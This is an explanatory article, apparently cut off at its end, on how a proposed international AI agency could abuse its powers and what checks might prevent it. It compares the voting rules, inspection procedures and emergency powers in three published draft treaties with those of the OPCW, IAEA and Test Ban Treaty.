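# Institutional checks against abuse by an international AI agency

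## What an international AI agency would do, and what abuse would mean

An international AI agency would be a treaty organisation with powers over AI development in its member states. None exists, but researchers, advocates and some heads of government have proposed one. They usually argue that an AI system built in one country could seriously harm others, and that no government will restrain its own companies for long while it suspects its rivals of cheating. An agency strong enough to deal with that problem could also do harm. Its officials might read a company's secrets, close a laboratory or shut a country out of the technology. National courts would probably offer no remedy, because international organisations are normally immune from being sued in them.

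Most designs borrow their structure from older treaty organisations. A governing board, made up of a small group of member states, takes the main decisions. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the daily work under a chief official, usually titled Director-General. The full membership meets from time to time in an assembly. Institutional checks are the rules and offices that keep all of these people within their powers. They include voting thresholds, courts, time limits and rights of exit.

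### Inspecting, licensing, building

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. Several of these models give an organisation little that anyone could misuse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the pattern for one of them, publishes scientific assessments and is, by its own motto, "never policy-prescriptive". A forum for agreeing on norms can only persuade. The need for checks becomes serious when a body enforces standards or restrictions, or conducts joint research.

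An inspecting agency would check whether states keep their promises. Members would declare their large stocks of AI chips, the data centres that house them, and the big training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) on their territory. Inspectors would then compare these declarations with chip counts, power use and computer logs. Some designs add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites at another member's request. The agency would then issue a compliance finding, a formal decision on whether a state has met its obligations. The agency could not switch anything off, but its power to issue findings would be considerable, because a finding might bring sanctions on a country or give its rivals a pretext for harsher action.

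A licensing agency would decide in advance who may train which AI systems. Its rules would typically depend on something measurable, such as the amount of computation in a training run. Developers would need permission to exceed one threshold, and nobody could exceed a second, higher one. Some already support licensing at the national level. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, asked every country to license AI systems twice, before development and again before release, and to halt work on AI that improves itself. An international agency would make these decisions instead of national regulators. It could refuse a licence, attach conditions, revoke it or order a halt. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants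 to stop the race to superintelligence, relies on such restrictions.

In the most ambitious proposals, the agency builds advanced AI itself with its members' money, chips and researchers, perhaps while everyone else is banned from doing so. It would hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and decide who may use the system and for what. This design would give an abuser more power than the other two. Someone who captured the agency might control the most capable AI system in the world and no longer need governments, whereas someone who captured an inspectorate would control its reports but still depend on governments to act on them.

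Proposals often combine these functions. *International AI Institutions* raises the possibility of a dual mandate like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. A combined agency has more power over its members, because officials who provide access to AI systems can also withhold it from a government that complains.

### What counts as abuse

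Abuse here means that officials or members use a power for a purpose the treaty does not serve, or use a power the treaty never gave them. An agency that closes a laboratory on good evidence, under a rule the members accepted, has done its job, however much the laboratory loses. If the evidence later turns out to be wrong, the agency has made a mistake that may call for compensation but is not abuse.

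Selective enforcement is probably the hardest form of abuse to detect, because each decision can look correct on its own. Suppose inspectors visit one country's data centres ten times in a year and a comparable country's once. Every visit may be lawful, and the abuse becomes apparent only when someone compares the two countries' records. Someone outside the secretariat therefore needs access to both.

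Leaking happens when an inspector passes what he has seen to a member state's intelligence service, out of loyalty, for money or under pressure. A leak could be unusually damaging in AI because anyone who copies a file of model weights has the product itself, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot carry away an enrichment plant. Even without access to weights, inspectors might learn the location and layout of sites that a rival would like to sabotage.

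An agency can also drift beyond its mandate. Officials with authority over dangerous training runs might use it against lawful speech that a model produces, or to shield one member's companies from competition. Because each step can seem like a reasonable reading of a vague clause, drift rarely looks like a seizure of power. Emergency powers, which let an agency act immediately without waiting for the normal approval, can expand in a similar way. A ninety-day halt might be renewed repeatedly until, after three years, nobody can say what would count as the end of the emergency.

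The last form of abuse is retaliation. The agency might put a government next on its inspection list for criticising the agency's head, or cut off a member's access to shared AI systems in the same week that the member gives notice to leave. Retaliation is especially serious because it disables the other checks. Members that fear it will not complain, and the lack of complaints can be mistaken for proof that the agency is behaving well.

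### Who commits it

The same act needs a different remedy depending on who is behind it. When a staff member leaks a secret, the agency's head and board normally both want it stopped. Vetting, access logs, audits and dismissal can do much to prevent such leaks, and the agency can carry out most of these measures itself.

These tools don't work against the agency's head, who controls them. The head appoints the staff who deal with the auditors, schedules inspections and decides what reaches the board, so a board that relies on the head's reports will be the last to learn of abuse. Checks on the head have to come from outside the secretariat, through fixed terms, prior approval for serious actions, a channel for staff to reach the board directly, and a procedure for removal.

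Abuse by a majority of members is even harder to check. When most of the board votes to punish a rival, the vote may follow every rule, and the board is the body that would normally correct an abuse. The remaining checks are rules that protect a minority, such as a supermajority requirement (a threshold above one half of the votes), a court that can annul decisions, or the right to withdraw. A powerful state can also abuse the agency without a majority of its own, by pressuring smaller members or the agency's head to act for it.

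A check against abuse by one of these actors can make abuse by another easier. A board that can easily dismiss the agency's head can remove one who abuses the office, but it can also remove an honest one who reports something the majority would rather not hear. Secure tenure protects both. Designers therefore have to decide first which danger is greater, and the answer will differ between an inspectorate, whose value lies mostly in its independence, and an agency that builds advanced AI, where an independent head is rather alarming.

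### Two ways for a check to fail

A check can fail by letting a wrongful action through or by blocking a needed one. Suppose the secretariat reports a secret training run and asks for a halt. If the agency's head alone can order the halt, a false or malicious report may shut down an innocent project. If every board member must agree, a member that hosts the run can block the halt with one vote. Given the same evidence, each additional required approval makes a wrongful halt less likely but makes a needed halt more likely to be blocked. Delay can have much the same effect as blocking, since a halt ordered after the training run has finished is worth little.

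Some safeguards avoid this trade-off. Better evidence, or a second team that examines it independently, can reduce both errors at once, though this usually takes more time and reduces secrecy. The trade-off is sharpest for rules that only change how many people must approve.

The effect of a voting rule also depends on what happens when the board reaches no decision. If a run may go ahead unless the board votes to stop it, a group able to block decisions protects developers, but if every run needs a licence, the same group can stop any developer it dislikes. A demanding voting rule meant to prevent abuse can then enable it. Proposals that recommend "a high threshold" are therefore incomplete unless they say which decision it applies to.

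People who expect one unrestrained training run to end in catastrophe will accept many mistaken halts to avoid missing a warranted one, while people who fear a permanent world regulator will not. No voting rule settles that disagreement. It is easier to agree on which mistakes can be reversed. A developer can resume after a mistaken three-month pause and perhaps claim compensation, but nobody can recall leaked weights. There is therefore a reasonable case for an agency that orders short pauses quickly but is strict about access to secrets.

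### Three older institutions, and why none of them fits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. All members sit in its General Conference, but a smaller Board of Governors takes most of the important decisions. The Director General leads the secretariat, which employs the inspectors. States declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. If a state breaks its obligations, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. Software is harder to track than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because it is easily copied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the source of much of the IAEA's inspection work, also lets five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and requires full inspection only of the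 other parties, whereas an AI agency would have to begin with the strongest states, because the leading developers are there.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), in Geneva, settles trade disputes between its members. All members sit on the General Council, which also meets as the Dispute Settlement Body. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case, and the founding agreements provide for appeal to a standing Appellate Body. A state that loses and does not comply may face retaliatory tariffs. The WTO has no inspectorate, its staff have little power over members, and its cases can run for years over mostly financial harms. Its record is therefore most useful for understanding how members treat a tribunal they dislike, and of little use for understanding a secretariat that escapes its members' control.

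The European Union goes much further. The European Commission proposes laws and polices compliance with them. The Council, where national ministers vote, and the elected European Parliament adopt most of those laws. The Court of Justice can annul what these institutions do, and an Ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration but cannot annul anything. Nowhere else have states put international officials under such close legal control. But members accept the Court's authority as a condition of membership, and their national courts routinely apply EU law. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a court with that reach, and neither seems likely to start with AI.

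### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have asked for much less than the researchers have designed. On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. This is closest to an inspecting agency, but a cautious version, since the institution could enable verification without sending inspectors, and convening states is a much weaker power than ordering a halt. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), published four days later, put the number of countries at 26. The United States and China were not among them.

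President Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported a new bilateral dialogue due to meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, and the quoted passages describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, but do not mention inspection.

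Britain wants something broader. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact's four guardrails are human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for the public good. The announcement mentions "independent experts" but proposes no treaty body to employ them. Even so, the plan faces American reservations, China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The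 Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Some of the pressure comes from people who have run international institutions. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued in September that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty provides for challenge inspections. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson repeated a call for an international AI safety body that The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs, had made in May 2023 (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*). She complained that the commitments made in Seoul were voluntary, and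 that expertise in governments and international organisations was struggling to keep pace with the technology.

Analysts at Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, doubt that better summits or clearer principles can break the deadlock. They think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. If they are right, negotiators may have to write an agency's founding treaty in a hurry, when demand for emergency powers is highest and there is little patience for courts, audits and expiry dates.

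## Safeguards in the published draft AI treaties

A few researchers have drafted treaties for an international AI agency, complete with articles, voting rules and numbers. Three drafts are detailed enough to show who could stop whom. Two would ban the most dangerous AI development and police the ban, and the third would create a joint project to build advanced AI. No government has adopted any of them, and the drafters call many of the details guesses.

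### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published it in November. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries would declare every sizeable cluster of AI chips and open it to inspectors. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that make up training, and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as many operations to train.

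The agency has a governing board, the Executive Council, and a secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General. It has no assembly. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. It appoints the Director-General, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections, judges disputes and amends the treaty. It may invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. The two members could admit others, and the drafters expect that states with real leverage over AI development might join.

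Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic because the two countries lead the field, no agreement would work without them, and a small council can change the rules quickly. Both rivals must also agree to every council decision, so neither can turn the agency against the other. For example, a false finding that China had violated the agreement would need China's vote.

The council can't find a member in violation without that member's consent, even when the accusation is true. Suppose China suspects a secret training run in Nevada. It notifies the United States, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is poor, China may ask the council for a challenge inspection, but the council consists of China and the United States, so the United States can block it. China can't obtain a compliance finding either, because no article requires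 an accused member to recuse itself. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council votes to stop it.

If the United States agreed to an inspection, it would have to open the site within 24 hours. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, though the secretariat keeps lists of acceptable names so that they don't have to start from scratch each time. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the limit. The cap is a sensible guard against harassment, but it is redundant for the two council members because each can already refuse every inspection.

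If the agency deadlocks, MIRI's draft treaty relies on states acting outside it. The United States and China would each use their intelligence services to verify compliance, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state or company when it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. They must be a last resort and proportionate, and may not serve as a pretext for seizing territory. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression.

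The council reviews every such action afterwards, but if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country on weak evidence, it could veto the verdict. Even without the council's consent, the attacking state must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, giving the purpose of the attack, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other governments could at least compare that statement with what happened.

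### Everyone else under the MIRI draft

Countries outside the council have much weaker protection, and the clearest example is the rule for medium-sized training runs. Before such a run begins, inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve it in writing, on site. Either may refuse or demand changes. The article sets no deadline for their answer, does not restrict the grounds for refusal and offers no appeal. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the 10²² threshold in roughly a week, and a well-funded university laboratory may own that many. A university in Brazil would therefore need permission from two foreign governments for work that the treaty regards as probably safe.

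The same holds for the machines that make AI chips. The council must approve any sale between two parties by consensus, based on the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The council may also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Both rules are meant to prevent a country from joining, building up its chip industry under the treaty's protection and then quitting to race ahead. But a government could use them just as well to keep foreign competitors small, and a country that suspected this could complain only to the council.

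Under this draft, the secretariat must pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding any of it. This gives those two countries a strong check on the secretariat, because they could compare a doctored report with the raw data. For a third country, it means that two foreign powers receive the location of each of its declared chip clusters, along with the types, quantities and serial numbers of the chips. The draft places useful limits on what the agency collects. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of a training site, and the secretariat's access to training data is supervised and logged. The secretariat must still share whatever it does collect with both countries.

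Finally, the council can amend the treaty for all parties, including those that oppose the change, once its members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. All parties attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the text. To withdraw over an amendment, a state would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters.

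### The agency's head in the MIRI draft

The Director-General serves four years, renewable once, and the council can recall him or her by consensus. If a Director-General quietly favours China, the United States cannot remove that person before the term ends, because China can block the recall. The consensus rule also protects an honest Director-General who has offended one of the two governments. Reappointment weakens that protection, because a Director-General who wants a second term must be acceptable to both governments near the end of the first.

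The head may immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, or the boundary of forbidden research when inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either power can veto it. This is the clearest limit on emergency power in the draft, but the article doesn't say whether the head may reissue the same change after it lapses, which would allow endless renewal.

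If the secretariat lowers a threshold, the change expires within a month, but its other powers have no such time limit. If monitoring finds worrying behaviour in a model, the secretariat can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe, even if that takes years. It can also classify research as banned and order chips switched off when it has no reliable way to verify their use. The head can exempt an activity from the training limits on the ground that it is safe, and the exemption stands unless a council member vetoes it.

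MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account published in May 2026, says that council members may veto the secretariat's decisions in general. If so, the American or Chinese government could end a pause that one of its own developers objected to, while a Korean developer would have to persuade Washington or Beijing to take up its case.

The treaty places few internal controls on the Director-General. The secretariat has a division for legal matters and compliance, but the Director-General can create and disband divisions, and no provision exempts this one. The whistleblower article voids confidentiality contracts that would prevent a report, offers asylum to informants and their families, and treats retaliation as a breach of the treaty. But its examples of what might be reported are all things a state or company might do, such as hiding chips or falsifying declarations. An official could report the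 Director-General through the secretariat's confidential channel or to a government, but it is unclear whether the protections would apply.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their plan, including the tracking of researchers, for authoritarian ends. They reply that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and one to ten people might control it. For readers who share their view of the danger, this is a good argument for having an agency. It has little bearing on whether the agency should have a complaints office, since such an office would hardly slow the ban.

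The 2026 versions keep the same design. MIRI now describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two countries, which makes a wider membership sound less likely than before. It also suggests the council could act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, a strange description of a body whose two members are each other's most likely opponents. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the original title. They left out the treaty articles, referred readers to the full paper, and repeated that the council can grow "as appropriate and necessary".

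### A wider version of the same treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Much of the draft's wording matches MIRI's articles, but it distributes power very differently. It is undated but probably older than MIRI's version, because MIRI's commentary still refers once to an "International Superintelligence Agency", which exists only in the book's version.

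That agency has an assembly, the Conference of the Parties, in which every state has one vote. The conference sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats but have no veto. Most council decisions, including those on challenge inspections, require a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the head requires two thirds.

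With all fifteen members present, eight votes can send inspectors into any member state, including the United States. Removing the head takes ten votes, so six members can block it. The five permanent members would need one more vote to protect a head they liked. Ten members make a quorum, so if a majority means a majority of those present, six states could order an inspection when only ten attend.

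Some of the rules that MIRI later dropped would have protected smaller countries:

- The agency has thirty days to respond to a notice of a medium-sized training run, and silence counts as approval. It can extend the period as often as it likes, but a party may appeal against excessive delay to the head or the council.
- Information about declared runs stays inside the agency unless it finds a violation, and then all parties receive enough of it to judge for themselves.
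- An amendment needs the acceptance of every party. MIRI's version asks only the council.

The appeal against delay is limited, since it goes to the official responsible for the delay or to the board that supervises that official. But it is the only appeal in either version against the agency's handling of a training run.

The wider draft is also vulnerable, in its case to abuse by a majority. Eight governments with no leading AI developers could inspect American sites up to twenty times a year, and could raise that limit by the same majority. They could also keep the head's emergency changes in force past the thirtieth day, even if both the United States and China objected. A state that lost such a vote would have no court to appeal to. In both versions the council hears disputes, and the commentary mentions the International Court of Justice only when describing the Chemical Weapons Convention.

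According to the annotations to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, governments may refuse to give an international organisation so much authority, or may doubt that it would stay independent of its strongest members. The annotations suggest starting with the United States and China as an alternative, and MIRI's version does this. The US and Chinese governments are probably more likely to accept that version, but every other government loses its vote.

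### Forethought's shareholder model

The third draft, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), is for an agency that builds AI. Forethought describes this research note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The agency would be modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, with votes allocated according to shares.

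The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the training limit and have not attacked members. The remaining 23% is for sale, in stages, to other countries and to companies.

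Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can carry them alone. Everyone else together has at most 48 points, so no decision of any kind can pass against it. Forethought intends this because it expects that the United States would refuse to join on worse terms, and that having a clear majority holder would speed up decisions.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes cast, including the choice of company to build the AI, the limits on the values it is trained to follow, its release, and amendments to the treaty. If all 100 points are cast, the United States needs 14⅔ points beyond its own 52. The eight other founders together have 15, so a united group of founders could pass a decision with a third of a point to spare. Opponents would need more than 33⅓ of the remaining 48 points to block the United States, which the other founders could not reach without many allies.

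The two-thirds rule is a real constraint when every share votes, but companies can own shares they cannot vote. If only voting shares count, the 52 American points make up two thirds of the vote once the total number of voting points falls to 78.

| Points without a vote | Points that vote | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% |
| 22 held by companies | 78 | 66.7% |
| All 23 for sale, held by companies | 77 | 67.5% |
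| The 10 reserved points, plus 12 held by companies | 78 | 66.7% |
| The 10 reserved points, plus all 23 for sale | 67 | 77.6% |

The last two rows matter because it is unclear whether the reserved points carry votes. The note ties votes to equity, which suggests that they do. But the treaty text in its appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive and non-members in good standing do not, which suggests that they don't. If they don't, American companies could give the US government two thirds of the vote by buying 12 points.

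This problem is worse at the start, because the 23 points go on sale in stages and nobody has bought any on the first day. If unsold points carry no votes, the United States begins with at least 67.5 per cent of the vote and keeps its two-thirds majority until other countries have bought more than one point, or more than eleven if the reserved points also carry no votes. The project would probably choose its developer and set the first limits on the AI's values in that period, when the United States could make both decisions alone.

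A different way of counting gives nearly the opposite result. If the threshold is two thirds of all equity, every share without a vote in effect counts as a vote against. Since 33 points carry no vote, only 67 can be cast, and a decision needs 66⅔. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block it. The treaty text refers to two thirds of "vote share", which fits the first method better, but it doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the United States would need no one else's consent or nearly everyone's.

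In the main text of Forethought's proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, with each member counted equally. That is six of nine, so the United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The treaty text in the appendix omits this rule. It also omits the main text's physical checks on the United States, which are shared kill switches and the division of the encrypted model weights among the founders.

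The omissions are probably slips, but they affect important powers. Under the appendix alone, a United States with two thirds of the vote could amend the treaty, including its voting rules. It could also declare a country no longer in good standing, which would shut that country out of all AI-related trade. Good standing requires, among other things, that a country has not taken "aggressive action" against a member. That phrase is broad enough to cover a tariff dispute, and the text provides no hearing. Even the main text does not list changing the 10²⁷ limit or approving an outside training run among the major decisions that need a supermajority, so the American majority could presumably decide both.

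This fits poorly with Forethought's own aim that no single country should end up in control of superintelligence. Forethought acknowledges that the note's specifics are almost certainly wrong, and the problem is fairly easy to fix by stating the number of founders in the treaty and defining the two thirds. The flaw matters more here than it would in an inspectorate, because the design gives one country day-to-day control and relies on a short list of decisions to restrain it, so a gap in that list leaves very few other restraints.

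### The three drafts compared

None of the drafts creates a body outside the governing board to hear complaints about it. A company with a paused training run, or a country removed from the list of states in good standing, would have to appeal to the body that wronged it or to one of that body's powerful members. The drafts also provide for little routine disclosure. Both superintelligence treaties let the head release detailed test results if this might reduce the chance of human extinction, but neither requires the council to publish its votes or reasons, so outsiders would struggle to notice selective enforcement.

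| Device | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | Consensus of the council | Council majority; two thirds to appoint or recall the head; every party for amendments | Majority of votes by equity; two thirds for major decisions, plus two thirds of founders in the main text only |
| Governing board | United States and China at first | Fifteen states, ten of them elected | Countries with more than 1% of the investment |
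| Review body | The council itself | The council, which reports on protective actions to all parties | None |
| Emergency limit | Thirty days, then consensus; none on pauses | Thirty days, then a majority; none on pauses | No emergency clause |
| Expiry | None; review every three years | None; review every three years | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice and loss of larger chip clusters | The same | No clause |
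| Publication duty | Statement on each protective action | Statement on each protective action | None |

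## Voting thresholds: supermajorities, consensus and vetoes

The draft treaties' thresholds for an agency to act range from eight votes in fifteen to the agreement of the whole council. These are all k-of-n rules, under which a measure passes if at least k of the n votes support it. Opponents can block a measure if they hold more than n − k votes, because fewer than k votes then remain to support it. If each member has one vote, the smallest blocking minority is n − k + 1. On a board of nine that needs six votes, four members can block any measure, but three can't, because the other six are enough to pass it.

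Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips that would themselves enforce agreed rules, discuss who should be able to change those rules. They expect every major state to insist on having enough votes to block a change. Otherwise, it would have to fear that other states might combine to slow down the type of chip or AI model it mainly uses, either over a political quarrel or to force it to share its technology. They put this blocking share at "at least n-k", which is one vote too low, but the error doesn't affect their main point.

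### The price of a higher threshold

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes he will be on. A higher threshold reduces the harm that others can impose by outvoting him, and unanimity eliminates it. But a higher threshold also increases the time and effort needed to reach decisions, steeply so near unanimity, because each of the last few members can hold out for concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these two burdens. It need not be a simple majority, and it will be higher for decisions that could ruin him than for routine ones.

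This account works best when the danger is harmful action by the board. Unanimity doesn't protect against a failure to act, because a needed measure may come too late while its supporters bargain for the last objector's vote.

Suppose that nine board members decide independently how to vote. Each supports an abusive measure with probability 0.3, perhaps because of a misleading report or a favour owed, and a needed measure with probability 0.8. If each member votes yes with probability p, the chance of exactly i yes votes is the number of ways to choose i members out of nine, multiplied by pⁱ(1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ. If a measure needs at least k yes votes, the chance that it passes is the sum of these chances from i = k to i = 9.

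| Votes required | Abusive measure passes | Needed measure passes | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 98% | 5 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 91% | 4 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 74% | 3 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 44% | 2 |
| 9 | 0.002% | 13% | 1 |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six cuts the number of abusive measures that pass to about a quarter, and blocks fewer than seven in every hundred needed measures. Raising it from six to seven stops only two more abusive measures in every hundred, but blocks nearly eighteen more needed ones. If abusive and needed measures were proposed equally often, and passing an abusive one did as much harm as blocking a needed one, six votes would be slightly better than five. Someone who thought passing an abusive measure was ten times as harmful as blocking a needed one would prefer seven votes, and someone who thought the reverse would prefer five.

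These figures are too optimistic, because governments rarely vote independently. Suppose four of the nine always vote together, and the bloc is as likely to support each measure as a single government was before. With a threshold of six, the abusive measure now passes 14% of the time and the needed one only 79%. Both errors are more common, and the bloc can veto any measure. Splitting a state's votes among several delegates would probably not help, since Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their delegates vote alike.

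Members who aren't allied can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same secretariat report. A false report that convinces five of them will probably convince seven, so raising the threshold protects much less against a dishonest secretariat than the table suggests.

### Which side has to find the votes

The effect of a voting threshold depends on whether supporters or opponents of a measure have to reach it, and the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests differ on this.

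Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member state's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both governments sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to stop it.

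Because inspections are so easy to start, a state could request them to harass another. The convention deals with this mostly after the inspection. The council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers whether it should bear some of the cost. During the inspection, the accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996), a state that requests an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 council members, and the council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. An abstention therefore counts against the inspection, whereas under the chemical weapons rule it counts in favour. Once at work, the inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval and carry on unless a majority of all its members votes to stop them. This mixture is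 sensible because it requires broad support at the start but prevents a minority from ending an inspection that has begun to find something. It is untested because the treaty has never come into force. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

| Text | Council members | Enough to let an inspection start | Enough to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
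| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | 11 who do not vote against it | 31 |
| Test Ban Treaty | 51 | 30 | 22 |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Scher and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues took the chemical weapons procedure as their model and copied its right to request an inspection, but not the voting rule that makes a request hard to refuse. That rule excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote, so on a council of two nobody would be left to vote. They could instead have let an inspection go ahead unless both members objected. Since the accuser is unlikely to object to its own request, each power would in effect have an automatic right to inspect the other. The United States and China may find that hard to accept, which is perhaps why the draft requires consensus.

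The default matters just as much for rules about AI itself. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every major power must approve a new restriction, the power most willing to take risks sets the limit for all of them. But if the chips stop working when their current rules expire, the most cautious power can halt AI development everywhere by withholding its signature, and a cynical one can threaten to do so to extract concessions. Some people might welcome that veto because they think a technology dangerous to everyone should need everyone's consent. Aarne and Petrie's basic design is a compromise in which new rules need the approval of every major power, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can keep the old ones in force.

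### An inspection nobody has requested

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The secretariat of the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention, still prepares for one, and the July 2025 council agenda included a report on the secretariat's readiness (OPCW, 2025).

The voting rule can hardly be the obstacle, since an accuser needs so little support. Specialists have usually looked for the obstacle in what happens before and after the vote. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and it risks an embarrassing result. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border, and can then keep them out of the suspected site for up to 108 hours more. That may be long enough for a guilty state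 to remove the evidence, and a clean report would then help it. The accused may also respond with a request of its own.

Governments can also ask for clarification or support an investigation of an alleged attack, and some have used force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation: if the United States knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons sites to bomb them in 2018, why did it not first ask for an inspection?

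The right to request a challenge inspection may deter cheating even if no state uses it, but nearly thirty years without a request can't show whether it does, or how often states would abuse an easy right to demand inspections. One discouraging lesson for an AI agency is that even a very permissive voting rule may leave challenge inspections unused if the accuser has too much to lose by requesting one.

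The same organisation has made better use of ordinary supermajorities. Its council prefers consensus in practice but can decide matters of substance by two thirds, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. In June 2018, the full membership used a two-thirds vote to create a team that would identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Under consensus, Russia could have blocked it. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that a Russian-backed proposal failed that November by 82 votes to 30. FDD (2024), a hawkish Washington think tank, partly credits these voting rules for Moscow's defeats in the organisation in 2023, when Russia lost its council seat for the first time. A Russian official would no doubt describe the same votes as a majority turning the organisation against one member, and a two-thirds rule permits that as readily as it permits legitimate enforcement.

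### Consensus and reverse consensus in the WTO

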